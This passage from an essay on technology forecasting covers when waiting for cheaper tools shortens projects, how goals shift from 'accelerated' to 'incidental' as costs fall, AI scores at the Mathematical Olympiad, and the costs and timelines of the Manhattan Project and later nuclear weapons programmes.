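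Trammell's main concern is a future in which AI systems do the research and their number grows very quickly. New copies could start with the same knowledge as the old ones. Human specialists need years of education, so a crash programme in a small field may run out of qualified people long before it runs out of money. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers and equipment has usually held back technology more than the difficulty of coordinating them, but he says that hardly anyone has studied how much that difficulty matters.

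Novick and Pardee suggested that forecasters learn about these limits by estimating how much faster a technology would improve if its funding doubled every year, and how much slower if it halved. If doubling the funding would barely change the date, most of the remaining time probably consists of steps that money cannot shorten.

### When waiting gives the result sooner

If tools improve quickly enough, a project can finish earlier by starting later. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a light-hearted paper with a serious calculation, showed this for long computer calculations. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. Someone has a fixed budget for one computer and a job that would take N months on the best machine it can buy today. If they wait s months before buying,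 then

total time = s + N × 2^(−s/18)

Waiting one more month adds a month to the total, but it also shortens the calculation by about 3.9%, since ln 2 / 18 is about 0.039. The saving is larger than a month only if the calculation would take longer than 18 / ln 2, or about 26 months. The buyer should therefore start at once if the job would take less than 26 months, and otherwise wait until it would take exactly that long. The best wait is

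26 × ln(N / 26) months

A calculation that would take 120 months if started today finishes soonest if the buyer waits about 40 months to start it. It then takes 26 months, for a total of about 66, which is 54 months less than starting immediately. The exact starting date isn't critical, since waiting 30 or 50 months gives a total of about 68.

The rate of improvement matters more. *Simulations* (2012), a critical review of computer simulation, uses the same 26-month figure but warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. If computers stopped improving on the day the 40-month wait began, the job would finish after 160 months, compared with 120 if it had started immediately.

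The result also depends on using the same computer until the job is done. Waiting helps when a project has to commit to the technology available when it starts. If the owner could instead rent the best machine available each month, at today's monthly cost and with no trouble moving the work across, a job started at once would take about 45 months. Any delay would make it finish later.

Epoch AI's *The longest training run* applies similar reasoning to training an AI model, which is also a long calculation. To use the most computing by a given date, a developer should train for a time equal to one divided by the growth rate. This is about 3.5 years if only hardware improves, but about 9 months if budgets grow too. In practice, according to a reply in *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, developers mostly weigh the gains from further training against the attention and market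 share they lose by releasing a model late. Scherer's model also includes this consideration, as the benefit of finishing early.

Spacecraft are an even stronger case, since their crews can't replace the engines on the way. Kennedy's *Interstellar Travel* (2006) applies what he calls the "wait calculation" to a trip to Barnard's Star, six light years away. At 150 kilometres per second, the journey would take 12,000 years. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, quotes an example from the paper in which speed doubles every 100 years. Travellers who waited 690 years could then make the trip in 100, arriving after 790 years in total.

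Leaving slightly earlier is a little better. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes Kennedy's best result as a wait of about 635 years and a journey of 145, or 780 in total. The method is the same as for computers, since 145 years is almost exactly 100 / ln 2 and 26 months is 18 / ln 2. Later ships would overtake anyone who left much before the best departure date, and anyone who left after it would arrive later. Kennedy's point was partly that civilisations should therefore not keep postponing the trip because faster ships are always on the way.

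These totals depend heavily on the assumed growth rate, and Heller (2017) warns in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* that small changes in that rate have dramatic effects. He compared an 1804 steam locomotive with the Voyager 1 spacecraft and found that top speeds had doubled about every 15 years, though he does not claim that the trend will continue. Using that rate in Kennedy's example would cut the total from 780 years to about 160.

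Heller also discusses Breakthrough Starshot, a proposal to use lasers to push tiny probes to a fifth of the speed of light. At the time, launch was planned for about 2040, but the historical trend would not reach that speed until 2191. If the proposal worked, one directed programme would reach that speed about 150 years ahead of the trend used in the wait calculation. A probe at that speed could reach the nearest star system in about 22 years, and Heller finds that once probes can travel that fast, waiting for a faster one brings no benefit.

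### When progress depends on people not waiting

These calculations assume that technology improves whether or not the project goes ahead, but some progress stops if everyone waits. A reader of Centauri Dreams described a calculation he ran in 1982 that took a year on a $100,000 computer. He could later have repeated it in under two hours on a $400 home computer, but waiting would have worked for him only because other people's purchases paid for the better machines.

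This problem may affect interstellar travel more than computing. The same reader thought that solar sails might benefit from strong materials developed for other uses, but that nobody would develop a drive powered by nuclear explosions unless they wanted to travel in space.

Kennedy replied on the same page that his method works for any steady pattern of growth and matters most to groups racing each other to a destination. This is a fair defence for a single group, but not if every group makes the same calculation and stops building ships. Kennedy expects growth to survive most shocks, and Centauri Dreams' *Growing Our Way to Centauri* (2006) describes his historical evidence, including Europe's recovery in trade and exploration after the Black Death. But the recovery of a whole economy after a disaster does not show that a particular kind of engine will improve when nobody is working on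 it.

People who wait can also miss the chance to learn. One Useful Thing's *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation* gives a first-hand account of helping to develop a game that guides teams through generating new ideas. Soon afterwards, the AI model GPT-4 could do much of the same job. Waiting had been an option, according to the article, but building the AI version required lessons learned from making the game. A commenter adds that an AI project, unlike a starship, can be upgraded partway through by switching to a better model. Both points favour starting with small, adaptable work and delaying the expensive commitments.

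### Choosing the start and the deadline together

The two effects can be combined by returning to Scherer's list of ten approaches, each with a 20% chance of success. Suppose that each approach takes a year and costs $10 million today, and that this cost halves every five years because of work elsewhere. The project spreads its approaches evenly over the time allowed and stops after a success. It has an 89% chance of reaching the goal by the deadline, at these average costs:

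| Start | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $100 million | $64 million | $43 million | $32 million |
| In 5 years | $50 million | $32 million | $21 million | $16 million |
| In 10 years | $25 million | $16 million | $11 million | $8 million |

Each row shows the trade-off between time and cost, and each column shows what the project gains from a more mature field. In this example, the technology became four times cheaper between one group's $100 million project and a later group's $8 million project. The rest of the more than 12-fold difference in spending came from allowing ten years instead of one, so comparing only the two totals would overstate how much cheaper the technology became.

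A funder who needs the result by a particular date has to weigh the lower prices of a later start against the shorter time it leaves. If the result is due in ten years, starting today and working steadily costs $32 million. Starting in either five or eight years costs $21 million. Starting in nine years costs $29 million, because rushing to finish in one year cancels most of the saving from lower prices.

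If the successful approach also needed two years of testing, every deadline in the table would be two years longer. No project could then produce the result within two years, whatever its budget, but a later project with better testing methods might.

The lower rows also assume that work elsewhere keeps reducing the cost. If that work stopped while the funder waited five years, finishing in the remaining five would cost $43 million instead of $21 million. The funder would then pay $11 million more than if it had started immediately.

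## Accelerated, gradual and incidental goals

Waiting lowers the cost of most goals, and if the cost falls far enough, smaller organisations can pursue them. A goal that once needed a national programme may later fit into a company's ordinary research budget, and later still a single laboratory may reach it with parts it can buy. This section describes these situations using the labels "accelerated", "gradual" and "incidental", which are working terms rather than established ones.

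From a chosen starting date, an *accelerated goal* needs a dedicated programme that spends well above the field's usual level to get the result earlier than it otherwise would arrive. The atomic bomb was an accelerated goal in the early 1940s. A *gradual goal* is one that the field's ordinary directed effort will reach at its usual pace. An *incidental goal* needs only a small last step, because spillover from other work supplies nearly everything else.

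Each label describes a goal as seen from a particular date, so the same goal can have all three in turn. In 1970, a small drone would have been an accelerated goal, because nobody sold sensors and batteries that were light enough, and developing them would have cost far more than anyone usually spent on model aircraft. Building one today mostly requires assembling bought parts, so it is now an incidental goal.

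A low price doesn't by itself make a goal incidental. Sequencing a human genome now costs a few hundred dollars, largely because instrument companies spent years trying to make it cheap. For someone who wanted cheap genome sequencing in 2004, it was therefore closer to a gradual goal than an incidental one.

### A $10 billion goal

Suppose a goal costs $10 billion in year 0 and nobody has reached it yet. Work in other fields cuts the cost by 90% every decade. The field usually spends up to $100 million on goals of this kind, and one laboratory can spare $1 million.

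| Start | Cost | Compared with the budgets | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | $10 billion | 100 times what the field usually spends | Accelerated |
| Year 10 | $1 billion | 10 times what the field usually spends | Accelerated |
| Year 20 | $100 million | The field's usual spending | Gradual |
| Year 30 | $10 million | Well within the field's usual spending | Gradual |
| Year 40 | $1 million | What one laboratory can spare | Incidental |

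The labels are defined for work that begins at once. A funder in year 0 who would be happy with a result in year 25 doesn't need a crash programme, because they can wait until year 20 and pay $100 million.

A funder who wants a result sooner pays much less for each year gained when the field is already close to reaching the goal by itself. If the project takes equally long whenever it starts, starting in year 10 instead of year 20 costs an extra $900 million, or $90 million for each year gained. Moving the start from year 10 to year 0 costs another $9 billion, or $900 million a year.

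The boundaries between the labels are also less sharp than they look in the table. In year 17 the goal costs about $200 million, only twice the usual sum, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that is "well above" it.

Each boundary is a *crossing date*, when the falling requirement meets the resources someone is willing to spend. If the cost falls at a steady rate, then

boundary year = years per tenfold fall × log₁₀(cost in year 0 ÷ budget)

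Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change to the example | Gradual from | Incidental from |
|---|---|---|
| None | Year 20 | Year 40 |
| Cost falls tenfold every 5 years | Year 10 | Year 20 |
| Cost falls tenfold every 15 years | Year 30 | Year 60 |
| The field usually spends $1 billion | Year 10 | Year 40 |
| The laboratory can spare $10 million | Year 20 | Year 30 |
| Both budgets grow by 5% a year | Year 17 | Year 33 |
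| Cost stops falling in year 25 | Year 20 | Never |

Mistakes about how fast the cost falls matter more than mistakes about the budgets. Doubling a budget brings its boundary forward by only about three years, but if each tenfold fall in cost takes 15 years instead of ten, the goal becomes incidental 20 years later. In the last row, the field can reach the goal at any time after year 20, but the laboratory never can because the cost levels off at about $32 million.

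### Whose budget counts

The boundaries between these labels depend on the funder's budget as well as the goal. A ministry that routinely funds $1 billion projects could treat this goal as ordinary work from year 10, while a start-up with $5 million would have to wait until year 33. The labels are still useful if people state the budget along with the date, as in "gradual from year 20 for a field that spends $100 million on such goals".

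Deciding what counts as the field is harder. Suppose a large technology company assigns 50 people to building a machine that proves theorems. The project may be enormous compared with university research on automated proof, but routine compared with the company's other AI research. People can therefore make the project look heroic or ordinary by choosing the narrower or broader field. Choosing the field before looking at the result helps prevent this, as does using the field that supplies most of the project's staff and money.

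### Machines at the Mathematical Olympiad

AI systems' results at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for people under 20, show how quickly a goal's label can change. Contestants have two four-and-a-half-hour sessions to solve six problems with full proofs. Each problem is worth seven points, so the maximum score is 42.

In 2024 Google DeepMind tried the problems with AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, systems specialised for mathematics. They solved four of the six, enough for a silver medal, but took two to three days, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). In 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI used more general reasoning models, and each scored 35 points (Chen, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, 2026). That was exactly the threshold for a gold medal, according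 to *Premieră mondială* (2026), an article in the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul. Five human contestants scored 42 that year.

In July 2026 two Chinese companies announced that their AI systems had earned full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), as only seven of the 666 human contestants did. Huawei used a system called Celia, and Xiaohongshu, a social media company known in English as RedNote, used a model called dots-note-3.0. Companies received the problems after the contestants had finished and had to submit their answers within a time limit. The Straits Times doesn't give the length of that limit, which may have differed from the contestants' nine hours. Xiaohongshu says that the rules prohibited human help and that the IMO's organisers marked the answers.

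Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the same problems to four other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that all four scored 42. But Jurnalul points out that AI agents based on Anthropic's model Claude, rather than the IMO's organisers, marked these answers. In one case, the agents may have been marking another version of Claude, and they could have missed the same kinds of gap in a proof that the model itself had missed.

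The best score changes over time, so the labels have to be applied to a fixed goal, such as a machine solving four of the six problems within three days. In 2024 this took specialised systems from one of the world's best-funded AI laboratories. By July 2026 Das could do it by giving the problems to models that other people had already built, so for him the goal was incidental. This conclusion doesn't depend much on the marking, because a model would still have solved four problems even if the agents had wrongly accepted two of its six solutions. However, the problems change every year, so the test was not quite the same.

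A more demanding goal is full marks within the contestants' nine hours, with official marking and no human help. The systems of 2024 and 2025 fell short of full marks, and those of 2026 may have met this goal, depending on the time limit. Full marks looks more like a gradual goal than an accelerated one for an AI industry that was already spending heavily on reasoning models in 2024, since several developers apparently got there within two years while competing to improve their models. It would look more accelerated if one of them had spent an unusual amount on the contest.

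### Whether the models trained for the contest

A general model may still have been trained specifically for the Olympiad. Full marks are good publicity, and the companies that submitted answers for official marking presumably prepared for the contest. Developers also have other reasons to train models on mathematics, one of which is that computers can check many of the answers.

The details of Xiaohongshu's model do not settle this question. Chen reports that dots-note-3.0 was still in beta testing and was the lightest of three related models; the two larger ones were meant for other uses and computing budgets. These facts suggest a general product more than a model built for one contest, but they are weak evidence of what it was trained on.

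A result can still be called incidental if it took some special training. Suppose a company spends $200 million on a general model that scores 30 points, and another $2 million of Olympiad training raises the score to 42. The Olympiad training costs only 1% as much as the general model, and nearly everything else needed for the result came from spillover. If the company instead had to spend $100 million on Olympiad training, most people would say it had worked directly towards the goal.

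Whether training counts as spillover or directed effort also depends on the company's purpose. Training a model on proofs is spillover if the purpose is to improve its programming, but directed effort if the purpose is to win at the IMO. A company may well have both purposes, in which case the training can't be divided exactly between the two categories.

A developer could measure the effect of special training by training a model twice, once without any Olympiad-style material, and comparing the scores. A small gap would suggest the result was largely incidental. Outsiders can't usually do this, but they can test models on difficult mathematics that the developers had little reason to prepare for.

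Das's results are weaker evidence. Models from four developers all did very well, but past Olympiad problems are public, so all four may have trained on them. Axiom Math also specialises in mathematics, so we can infer little about general models from its score. Das's own last step was clearly small, but we don't know how small it was for the developers.

### The date without the programme

Calling a goal accelerated implies that it would have been reached later without the programme, which nobody can observe. If a programme reaches the $10 billion goal in year 5, nobody can know whether ordinary work would have reached it in year 20.

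A programme can clearly have accelerated a result even when the number of years it saved is uncertain. Suppose forecasters in year 0 think that each tenfold fall in cost will take between seven and 15 years, and that two such falls would bring the goal within the field's ordinary spending. That would happen between year 14 and year 30. If we ignore the time the work itself takes, a programme that succeeds in year 5 has saved between nine and 25 years, so it has clearly brought the result forward. A programme that succeeds in year 13 may have saved 17 years or only one, and calling it an acceleration would be little more than a guess.

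Rival projects provide some evidence about what would have happened. Two laboratories reached the same score at the IMO in 2025, and two companies announced full marks in 2026. If any one of them had dropped out, that year's best score would probably have been the same. But the rivals were not independent, because they could read the same research and hire from the same pool of people, and each had a reason to hurry because the others were trying. Their results are therefore weak evidence of when a machine would have earned full marks if the whole industry had been less interested in mathematics.

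A large programme can also change the costs of other projects. If it publishes its methods or trains people who later leave, those projects become cheaper, and the original forecast no longer matches their actual costs. Forecasts written down before a programme begins are therefore more useful than later estimates for judging what other projects would have cost without it.

### Poor first versions and deliberate attempts

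While studying inventions for the research group AI Impacts, Korzekwa noticed that the first version of a new technology is almost always of little practical use, and that improvement then tends to speed up (*Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, 2022). He also noticed that lesser-known advances usually come before the famous one, and that experts disagree about which methods will work until someone succeeds.

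The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic took a whole day to send a message as long as a couple of tweets, and it stopped working after three weeks. The first steamship to cross was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first apparatus for purifying penicillin didn't make enough of the drug to save the first patient treated with it.

Whether a first achievement follows a poor early version therefore depends on the performance the goal requires. Poor versions usually come before a reliable telegraph service, for example, but a poor version is enough to achieve the goal of sending any message across the Atlantic by telegraph.

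A bare demonstration is also cheaper because the team can sacrifice anything the demonstration doesn't need. The first aircraft to fly across the Atlantic without stopping was a modified First World War bomber. Its builders could concentrate on range and give up features such as the ability to carry bombs, and it crash-landed in Ireland. Theodore Maiman built the first laser, whose light was too dim to photograph for publication, while his rivals worked on designs that had clearer practical uses but were much harder to get right.

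The transatlantic flight and the laser both came from deliberate attempts by several competing teams, but Korzekwa does not count how many of the inventions he examined did. His claim that first versions are "almost always" poor is an impression, and the atomic bomb is his clearest exception. He did not test the patterns he describes statistically, and he puts the chance that at least one of them is mostly wrong at roughly 50%.

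His examples probably also leave out many incidental goals. They came largely from a list of possible sudden jumps in technology, which favoured inventions with a clear measure of progress. People are less likely to track progress towards a by-product of other work. He also excludes achievements such as very large ships and tall buildings when the materials and methods already existed and someone only needed the money and desire to build one. Some incidental goals were probably excluded this way, so his examples can't show how common such goals are.

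Faster improvement after a first version would move the boundaries between accelerated, gradual and incidental goals. In Korzekwa's figures, the intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945, but about every six months for more than 15 years after the invention of the laser in 1960. These figures measure performance, and the cost of a fixed goal need not fall as quickly. Computer hardware is a counterexample to this speed-up, since its progress stayed smooth through major changes in the underlying technology.

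Suppose, though, that a programme reaches the $10 billion goal in year 10, and that the cost of repeating it then falls tenfold every five years instead of every ten. The cost would reach $100 million in year 15 and $1 million in year 25. The accelerated programme would then have produced the first result and also brought the goal within one laboratory's budget 15 years early. The goal would still not be incidental in the strict sense, because much of the laboratory's saving would come from earlier work on the same goal.

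Machine performance at the Olympiad loosely fits the same pattern. The 2024 systems were slow and left two problems unsolved. Two years later, according to the companies' own announcements, their successors had solved all six.

### Why spillover looks inevitable afterwards

Listing everything that other fields contributed to a goal after someone has reached it can make the result look inevitable, because the list leaves out the contributions that never arrived and the similar goals that nobody reached.

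Korzekwa warns that the advances before an invention may not have led directly to it, and the laser is a good example. Electrical discharge lamps were producing intense light by the 1930s, and scientists on the Manhattan Project developed an even brighter flash in the 1940s, so the laser can look like the next step in a trend on a graph of brightness. But knowing how to make a brighter lamp isn't enough to build a laser. Few of the researchers racing to build one expected the winning design to work.

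Penicillin shows that the last step can also take a long time. Doubts and misunderstandings about its chemistry and medical value largely caused a ten-year delay in its development. Alexander Fleming, who discovered it, insisted that it was suitable only for surface infections. Howard Florey and Ernst Chain developed it as an injection anyway. For years hardly anyone had thought this step was worth taking, though a historian could describe it as a small one from an existing discovery.

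In hindsight, a goal can therefore seem to have become incidental earlier than it did. Suppose the $1 million in year 40 of the example covers only the approach that succeeded, and that ten approaches looked equally promising at the time. A 90% chance of success would then have required trying nine of them, for $9 million. If costs kept falling at the same rate, the laboratory could not have afforded that until about year 50.

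## The atomic bomb, where money, time and expertise moved differently

The money, time and expertise needed to sequence a genome fell together, but those needed to build an atomic bomb did not. About twenty years after the first explosion, three inexperienced physicists could design a plausible bomb on paper. Yet most of the countries that began weapons programmes after 1970 failed, and they took longer on average than those that began earlier.

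The fixed goal here is a country's first successful nuclear explosion. It excludes missiles, larger weapons and a stockpile, although most programmes also paid for some of these.

### What the Manhattan Project cost

Scientists discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms that releases a bomb's energy, in December 1938. The United States had a working bomb six and a half years later. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) divides that time into about half a year without serious government involvement, three years of minor commitment and three years of major commitment, which began in September 1942. Ord uses "Manhattan Project" for the last period.

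The three years of minor commitment cost about $15 million, and the next three cost more than a hundred times as much. Some of the early time was lost in 1941, when British scientists sent a report arguing that a bomb was practical and the head of the American committee filed it away without showing it to his scientists.

Ord puts the cost of the whole American programme up to August 1945 at $1.83 billion. Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, gives $2.2 billion for 1942 to 1946, or about $22 billion in 2008 prices. Spending peaked at about 0.4% of national output and 1% of the federal budget. The programme was expensive for one weapon, but Ord calculates that it cost only as much as nine days of American war spending.

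The workforce peaked in June 1944 at a little over 125,000 people, almost one in every thousand Americans. Working conditions were bad and many people left, so about 500,000 worked on the project at some point. Between 6,000 and 10,000 of them were scientists, according to an estimate that Ord obtained from the Atomic Heritage Foundation.

Most of the money went on making fissile material, the specially prepared uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs:

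| What the money paid for | Share of the cost |
|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (mostly uranium) | 60% |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium) | 20% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (bomb research and design) | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Materials, smaller plants, overheads, aircraft and crews | 12% |

About two thirds of the Manhattan Project's total spending went to construction. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein therefore describes the project more as a huge collaboration between the military, government, industry and universities than as a scientific endeavour.

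The project depended on scientists more than science's small share of the spending suggests. Their salaries were low compared with the cost of a factory, but Ord thinks that no country could have gained many more elite scientists in those six and a half years, whatever it paid. The United States had many partly because its universities were well funded and partly because Hitler had driven Jewish scientists out of Europe.

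Early estimates of the cost were far too low. The British report of 1941 estimated that a uranium plant would cost $20 million, and the American plants cost more than 40 times that. Stine cites an early American estimate of about $148 million for the whole project. Vannevar Bush, the scientist who won President Roosevelt's approval for a larger effort, guessed $400 million, a fifth of the eventual cost. Wellerstein (2012), in *Do We Want Another Manhattan Project?*, argues that the project was a gamble with a low chance of success and looks like a safe investment only because it succeeded.

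### How much of the bill paid for haste

The project had a compressed schedule and paid for several approaches at once, as a team should in Scherer's model if it wants to finish sooner. People sometimes attribute most of the project's cost to this hurry. The budget allows a rough estimate of how much the hurry added.

The project developed a uranium bomb and a plutonium bomb in parallel, and used them within three days of each other. By Ord's figures, leaving out the uranium work at Oak Ridge would have cut the total cost by about 59%, and leaving out the plutonium plants would have cut it by about 21%. A project that tried one route first, without knowing which was cheaper, and stopped if it succeeded would have saved about 40% on average. If the first route had failed, the project would have saved less, because it would have paid for the second as well.

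Two large plants within Oak Ridge also did the same job by different methods. Each took about a quarter of the project's budget. The project eventually used them together, so neither was pure waste.

Haste probably raised costs in other ways that the budget doesn't show. Replacing so many workers must have been expensive, and a project with more time could have used smaller plants. But the money paid for several bombs, not just the first explosion, and for production that could continue after the war. About 4% of it went on aircraft and training their crews.

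So haste may well explain about half the bill, but these figures don't show that it explains most of it. That claim also confuses two causes. The project paid for both routes because it was in a hurry and because nobody knew which would work. Once both had worked, a later project could choose one and still move quickly, so some of the cost that seems due to haste was due to going first.

### What the next countries inherited

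The *catch-up cost* is the cost of matching a result that someone else has already achieved. Knowing that an atomic bomb could be built lowered this cost immediately. Before 1945, a government had to risk a large sum on a weapon that might prove impossible. Hiroshima removed that doubt, and Ord notes that the Soviet Union expanded its programme straight afterwards.

The American government also published an official account of the project, the Smyth Report, on 12 August 1945. It left out important technical details, but Ord thinks it would have greatly helped many other programmes. It was less useful to the Soviet Union, whose spies had already supplied most of the same information. By one Soviet estimate, they supplied 10,000 typed pages. Historians often estimate that the spying saved the Soviet programme one to two years.

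People carried knowledge too. British scientists worked at Los Alamos during the war. French scientists who had spent the war in the United States and Canada went home despite the objections of General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project. They became a foundation of the later French programme, according to the oral history *Robert S. Norris's Interview* (Voices of the Manhattan Project, 2018).

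If all this help had been decisive, later programmes should have been faster. The political scientist Jacques Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, collected the dates. He starts the clock when a government decided to pursue a bomb and stops it at the first successful test or, in a few cases, when usable weapons entered service without one. These are the programmes that succeeded:

| Country | Start | Years to first bomb |
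|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 4 |
| Britain | 1946 | 6 |
| France | 1954 | 6 |
| China | 1955 | 9 |
| Israel | 1958 | 15 |
| India | 1964 | 10 |
| Pakistan | 1972 | 18 |
| South Africa | 1974 | 5 |
| North Korea | 1980 | 29 |

If espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years, it would have needed five or six years without spying, about as long as Britain and France. None of the three was faster than the United States. But the American time is measured from 1942, after several years of research in two countries, and would be six and a half years if measured from the discovery of fission. The Soviet Union also had a small programme before 1945. The early differences are therefore less certain than they appear in the table.

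Money is harder to compare than time. Hymans (2012) reports in *Botching the Bomb* that Iraq spent $1 billion over ten years and produced no weapons-grade uranium. Adjusted for inflation, that is roughly a tenth of what the Manhattan Project cost. Because Iraq failed, its spending doesn't show what a bomb would have cost in the 1980s.

National wealth was a poor guide to success. China built a bomb despite a famine during its programme, while Iraq and Libya had oil money, spent heavily for years and failed. A country evidently needed a lot of money to build a bomb, but beyond some level more money didn't help much.

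### Three physicists and a paper bomb

In the spring of 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, began the Nth Country Experiment, named after the unknown next country to acquire a bomb. The laboratory hired young physicists and tested how much expertise a bomb required by seeing whether they could design one. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Just Declassified Cold War-Era Docs About DIY Nukes* describes three of them, fresh out of school and with no prior knowledge of the subject. The first two were David Dobson and David Pipkorn, according to the *Nth Country Experiment* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, and a physicist named Selden also took part.

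The summary report is dated March 1967, so the work took three years at most. According to the National Security Archive, which obtains and publishes declassified documents, the conclusion was that a government with limited resources could develop a "credible" weapon. Articles summarised by the Archive say the participants learned that their design, if built and tested, would have been about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

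This is good evidence that design expertise had become much easier to obtain. Los Alamos had needed some of the best physicists in the world, and two decades later a few beginners could do a comparable job on paper. But the beginners had the physics training a university could offer by the 1960s, and they knew that a bomb was possible. A country without such graduates would have had to train or recruit them first.

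The experiment left out nearly everything that had made the Manhattan Project expensive. Nobody built or tested the device, so nobody had to obtain fissile material or run a large organisation. Los Alamos and other research took only 8% of the project's budget, and paper design was only part of that.

### Why later programmes took longer

Hymans counts 17 countries that seriously pursued a bomb. All seven that started before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started in 1970 or later, only three had succeeded when he wrote in 2012, and they took about 17 years. Six had given up, and Iran's outcome was still uncertain.

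The fall in the success rate is more convincing than the rise in the average time. The later average is based on three very different programmes, and without North Korea it drops from about 17 years to 11.5. Hymans calls the data "hardly unimpeachable", because governments hide these programmes and researchers disagree about which ones to include. He moved the end of North Korea's programme from 2006 to 2009, for example, because he counts its first test as a failure. But he says other lists show the same trends.

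The slowdown also seems to have begun before 1970. The first four programmes took three to six years, while China, Israel and India, which started between 1955 and 1964, took nine to 15.

Hymans attributes the slowdown mainly to management. Building a bomb requires many scientists and technicians to cooperate and to report problems honestly. He argues that they do this when managers respect their professional judgement, and stop when political leaders rule them by fear and bribery. Most of the later programmes were in developing countries whose weak institutions couldn't protect scientists from such interference.

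Hymans's most vivid example is Iraq. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took over the programme in the 1980s. In 1987 he asked the head of one team how long it would take to get its first machine running. The man thought it would take two years but said one because he was afraid, and he was given 45 days. The team rushed, and an expensive component cracked in its first trial. According to a Carnegie Endowment review of Hymans's book (2013), Kamel also abruptly switched the programme from one method of making fissile material to another. Hymans thinks that by 1991 Iraq had enough equipment to build a bomb within a couple of years, but that its staff were too exhausted and divided to do it.

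Buying help from abroad did not solve this problem. Libya bought everything that the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had to sell, but when it gave up its weapons programme in 2003, inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates. In Argentina after the Second World War, President Juan Perón put his nuclear research under Ronald Richter, an Austrian physicist whom Hymans describes as part con man and part madman. Perón realised his mistake only after announcing to the world in 1951 that Richter had achieved controlled fusion. A government with few experts of its own may not be able to tell which foreign experts are genuine.

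The management theory also explains some of the successes. Soviet physicists kept a surprising amount of autonomy under Stalin, and how well China's programme did depended on whether the Communist Party could keep Mao Zedong out of it. But these judgements are easier to make in hindsight. Hymans concedes that the quality of a country's institutions is difficult to measure, and a historian who knows that a programme failed will probably find bad management in it.

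All three reviewers in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013) praise the book, but Matthew Fuhrmann thinks it should have paid closer attention to other explanations, and Gaurav Kampani isn't convinced that leaders' meddling caused the failures.

The most obvious alternative explanation for the slowdown is that other countries made the bomb harder to get. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, led to inspections and to controls on the export of nuclear equipment. Hymans accepts that these closed off the easiest routes, but argues that the controls became a serious obstacle only in the 1990s, at least 20 years after the slowdown began. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* supports his view that the treaty was weak at first. It lacked effective verification, and several countries with active weapons programmes did not join.

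His reply works well for the start of the slowdown but less well for the later part. North Korea, Libya and Iran were still trying to build bombs in the 1990s and 2000s, and stricter controls could have delayed them, whatever had slowed earlier programmes. The treaty's weakness in the 1970s also doesn't rule out diplomatic pressure from allies as a cause, because that pressure doesn't depend on the treaty.

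Military attacks have had mixed effects. Israel's 2007 air raid on a Syrian reactor site apparently set back Syria's programme. But Hymans argues that Israel's 1981 raid on an Iraqi reactor turned Saddam's vague intentions into a dedicated weapons project, and made the scientists keener to work on it.

Weaker urgency is harder to rule out. Hymans answers that his list includes only countries that had decided to build a bomb, and that France took just six years although several of its prime ministers tried to ignore the decision. He also suspects that leaders lose interest because a programme is going badly, rather than the other way round. These are good replies to the claim that later governments weren't serious, but they don't show that those governments were in as much of a hurry. The United States was at war in 1942 and willing to pay almost anything to finish sooner. A government in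 less danger might sensibly choose a slower and cheaper programme, which would look inefficient if we measured only its duration.

Different kinds of countries were also trying to build the bomb. By 1970 several of the most capable states already had it, and many others that could have built one had decided not to. Michael Chase, the third reviewer, points out that under Hymans's theory the countries most likely to succeed quickly are developed ones with good institutions, such as Japan and South Korea today. If such countries don't try and less well-organised ones do, the average programme gets slower even if a competent programme would have become faster.

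The *requirement* is what a competent project would need, so we can't conclude from Hymans's averages that it rose. He allows that a bomb may well have become easier to build in purely technical terms. South Africa's programme, which took five years, is the best evidence of how quickly a well-run later programme could build one. The American programme took only three, but South Africa was not fighting a world war. Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, two veterans of the American nuclear programme, claim that any well-industrialised country with enough determination could now build a bomb in less than three years, though no later programme on Hymans's list has done so. *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, a book chapter about how quickly governments could build a bomb if they chose to, calls the question "poorly understood".

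### What a forecaster in 1946 would have got wrong

By the 1960s, designing a bomb clearly took less expertise than before, but the expertise needed to run the whole programme had not fallen in the same way. A government still had to organise thousands of people over several years, and it couldn't learn to do that from published papers or buy the ability from Khan. After its wartime organisation declined, even the American programme languished until the late 1940s.

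The money required probably fell, but these cases don't show by how much. Later countries didn't need to pay for two routes as insurance, although Hymans finds that the great majority pursued both anyway, either together or in turn. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States developed a method of enriching uranium that Ord describes as about 50 times more efficient than the others. Enrichment had been the largest item in the Manhattan Project's budget, and the new method would have made it cheaper, though not necessarily by the same factor. Export controls later raised costs for countries that had to buy in secret.

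There is little sign that the minimum time needed to build a bomb fell, since neither the Soviet Union nor South Africa was faster than the United States. Research took less time once the answers were known, but countries still had to build plants and train people to operate them.

A forecaster in 1946 could have wrongly believed that the United States could keep the bomb to itself. The expertise was already spreading through spies, returning scientists and an official report. Wellerstein says that American policy after the war rested partly on the idea of a single atomic "secret" and a lasting monopoly, which the Soviet test of 1949 proved wrong.

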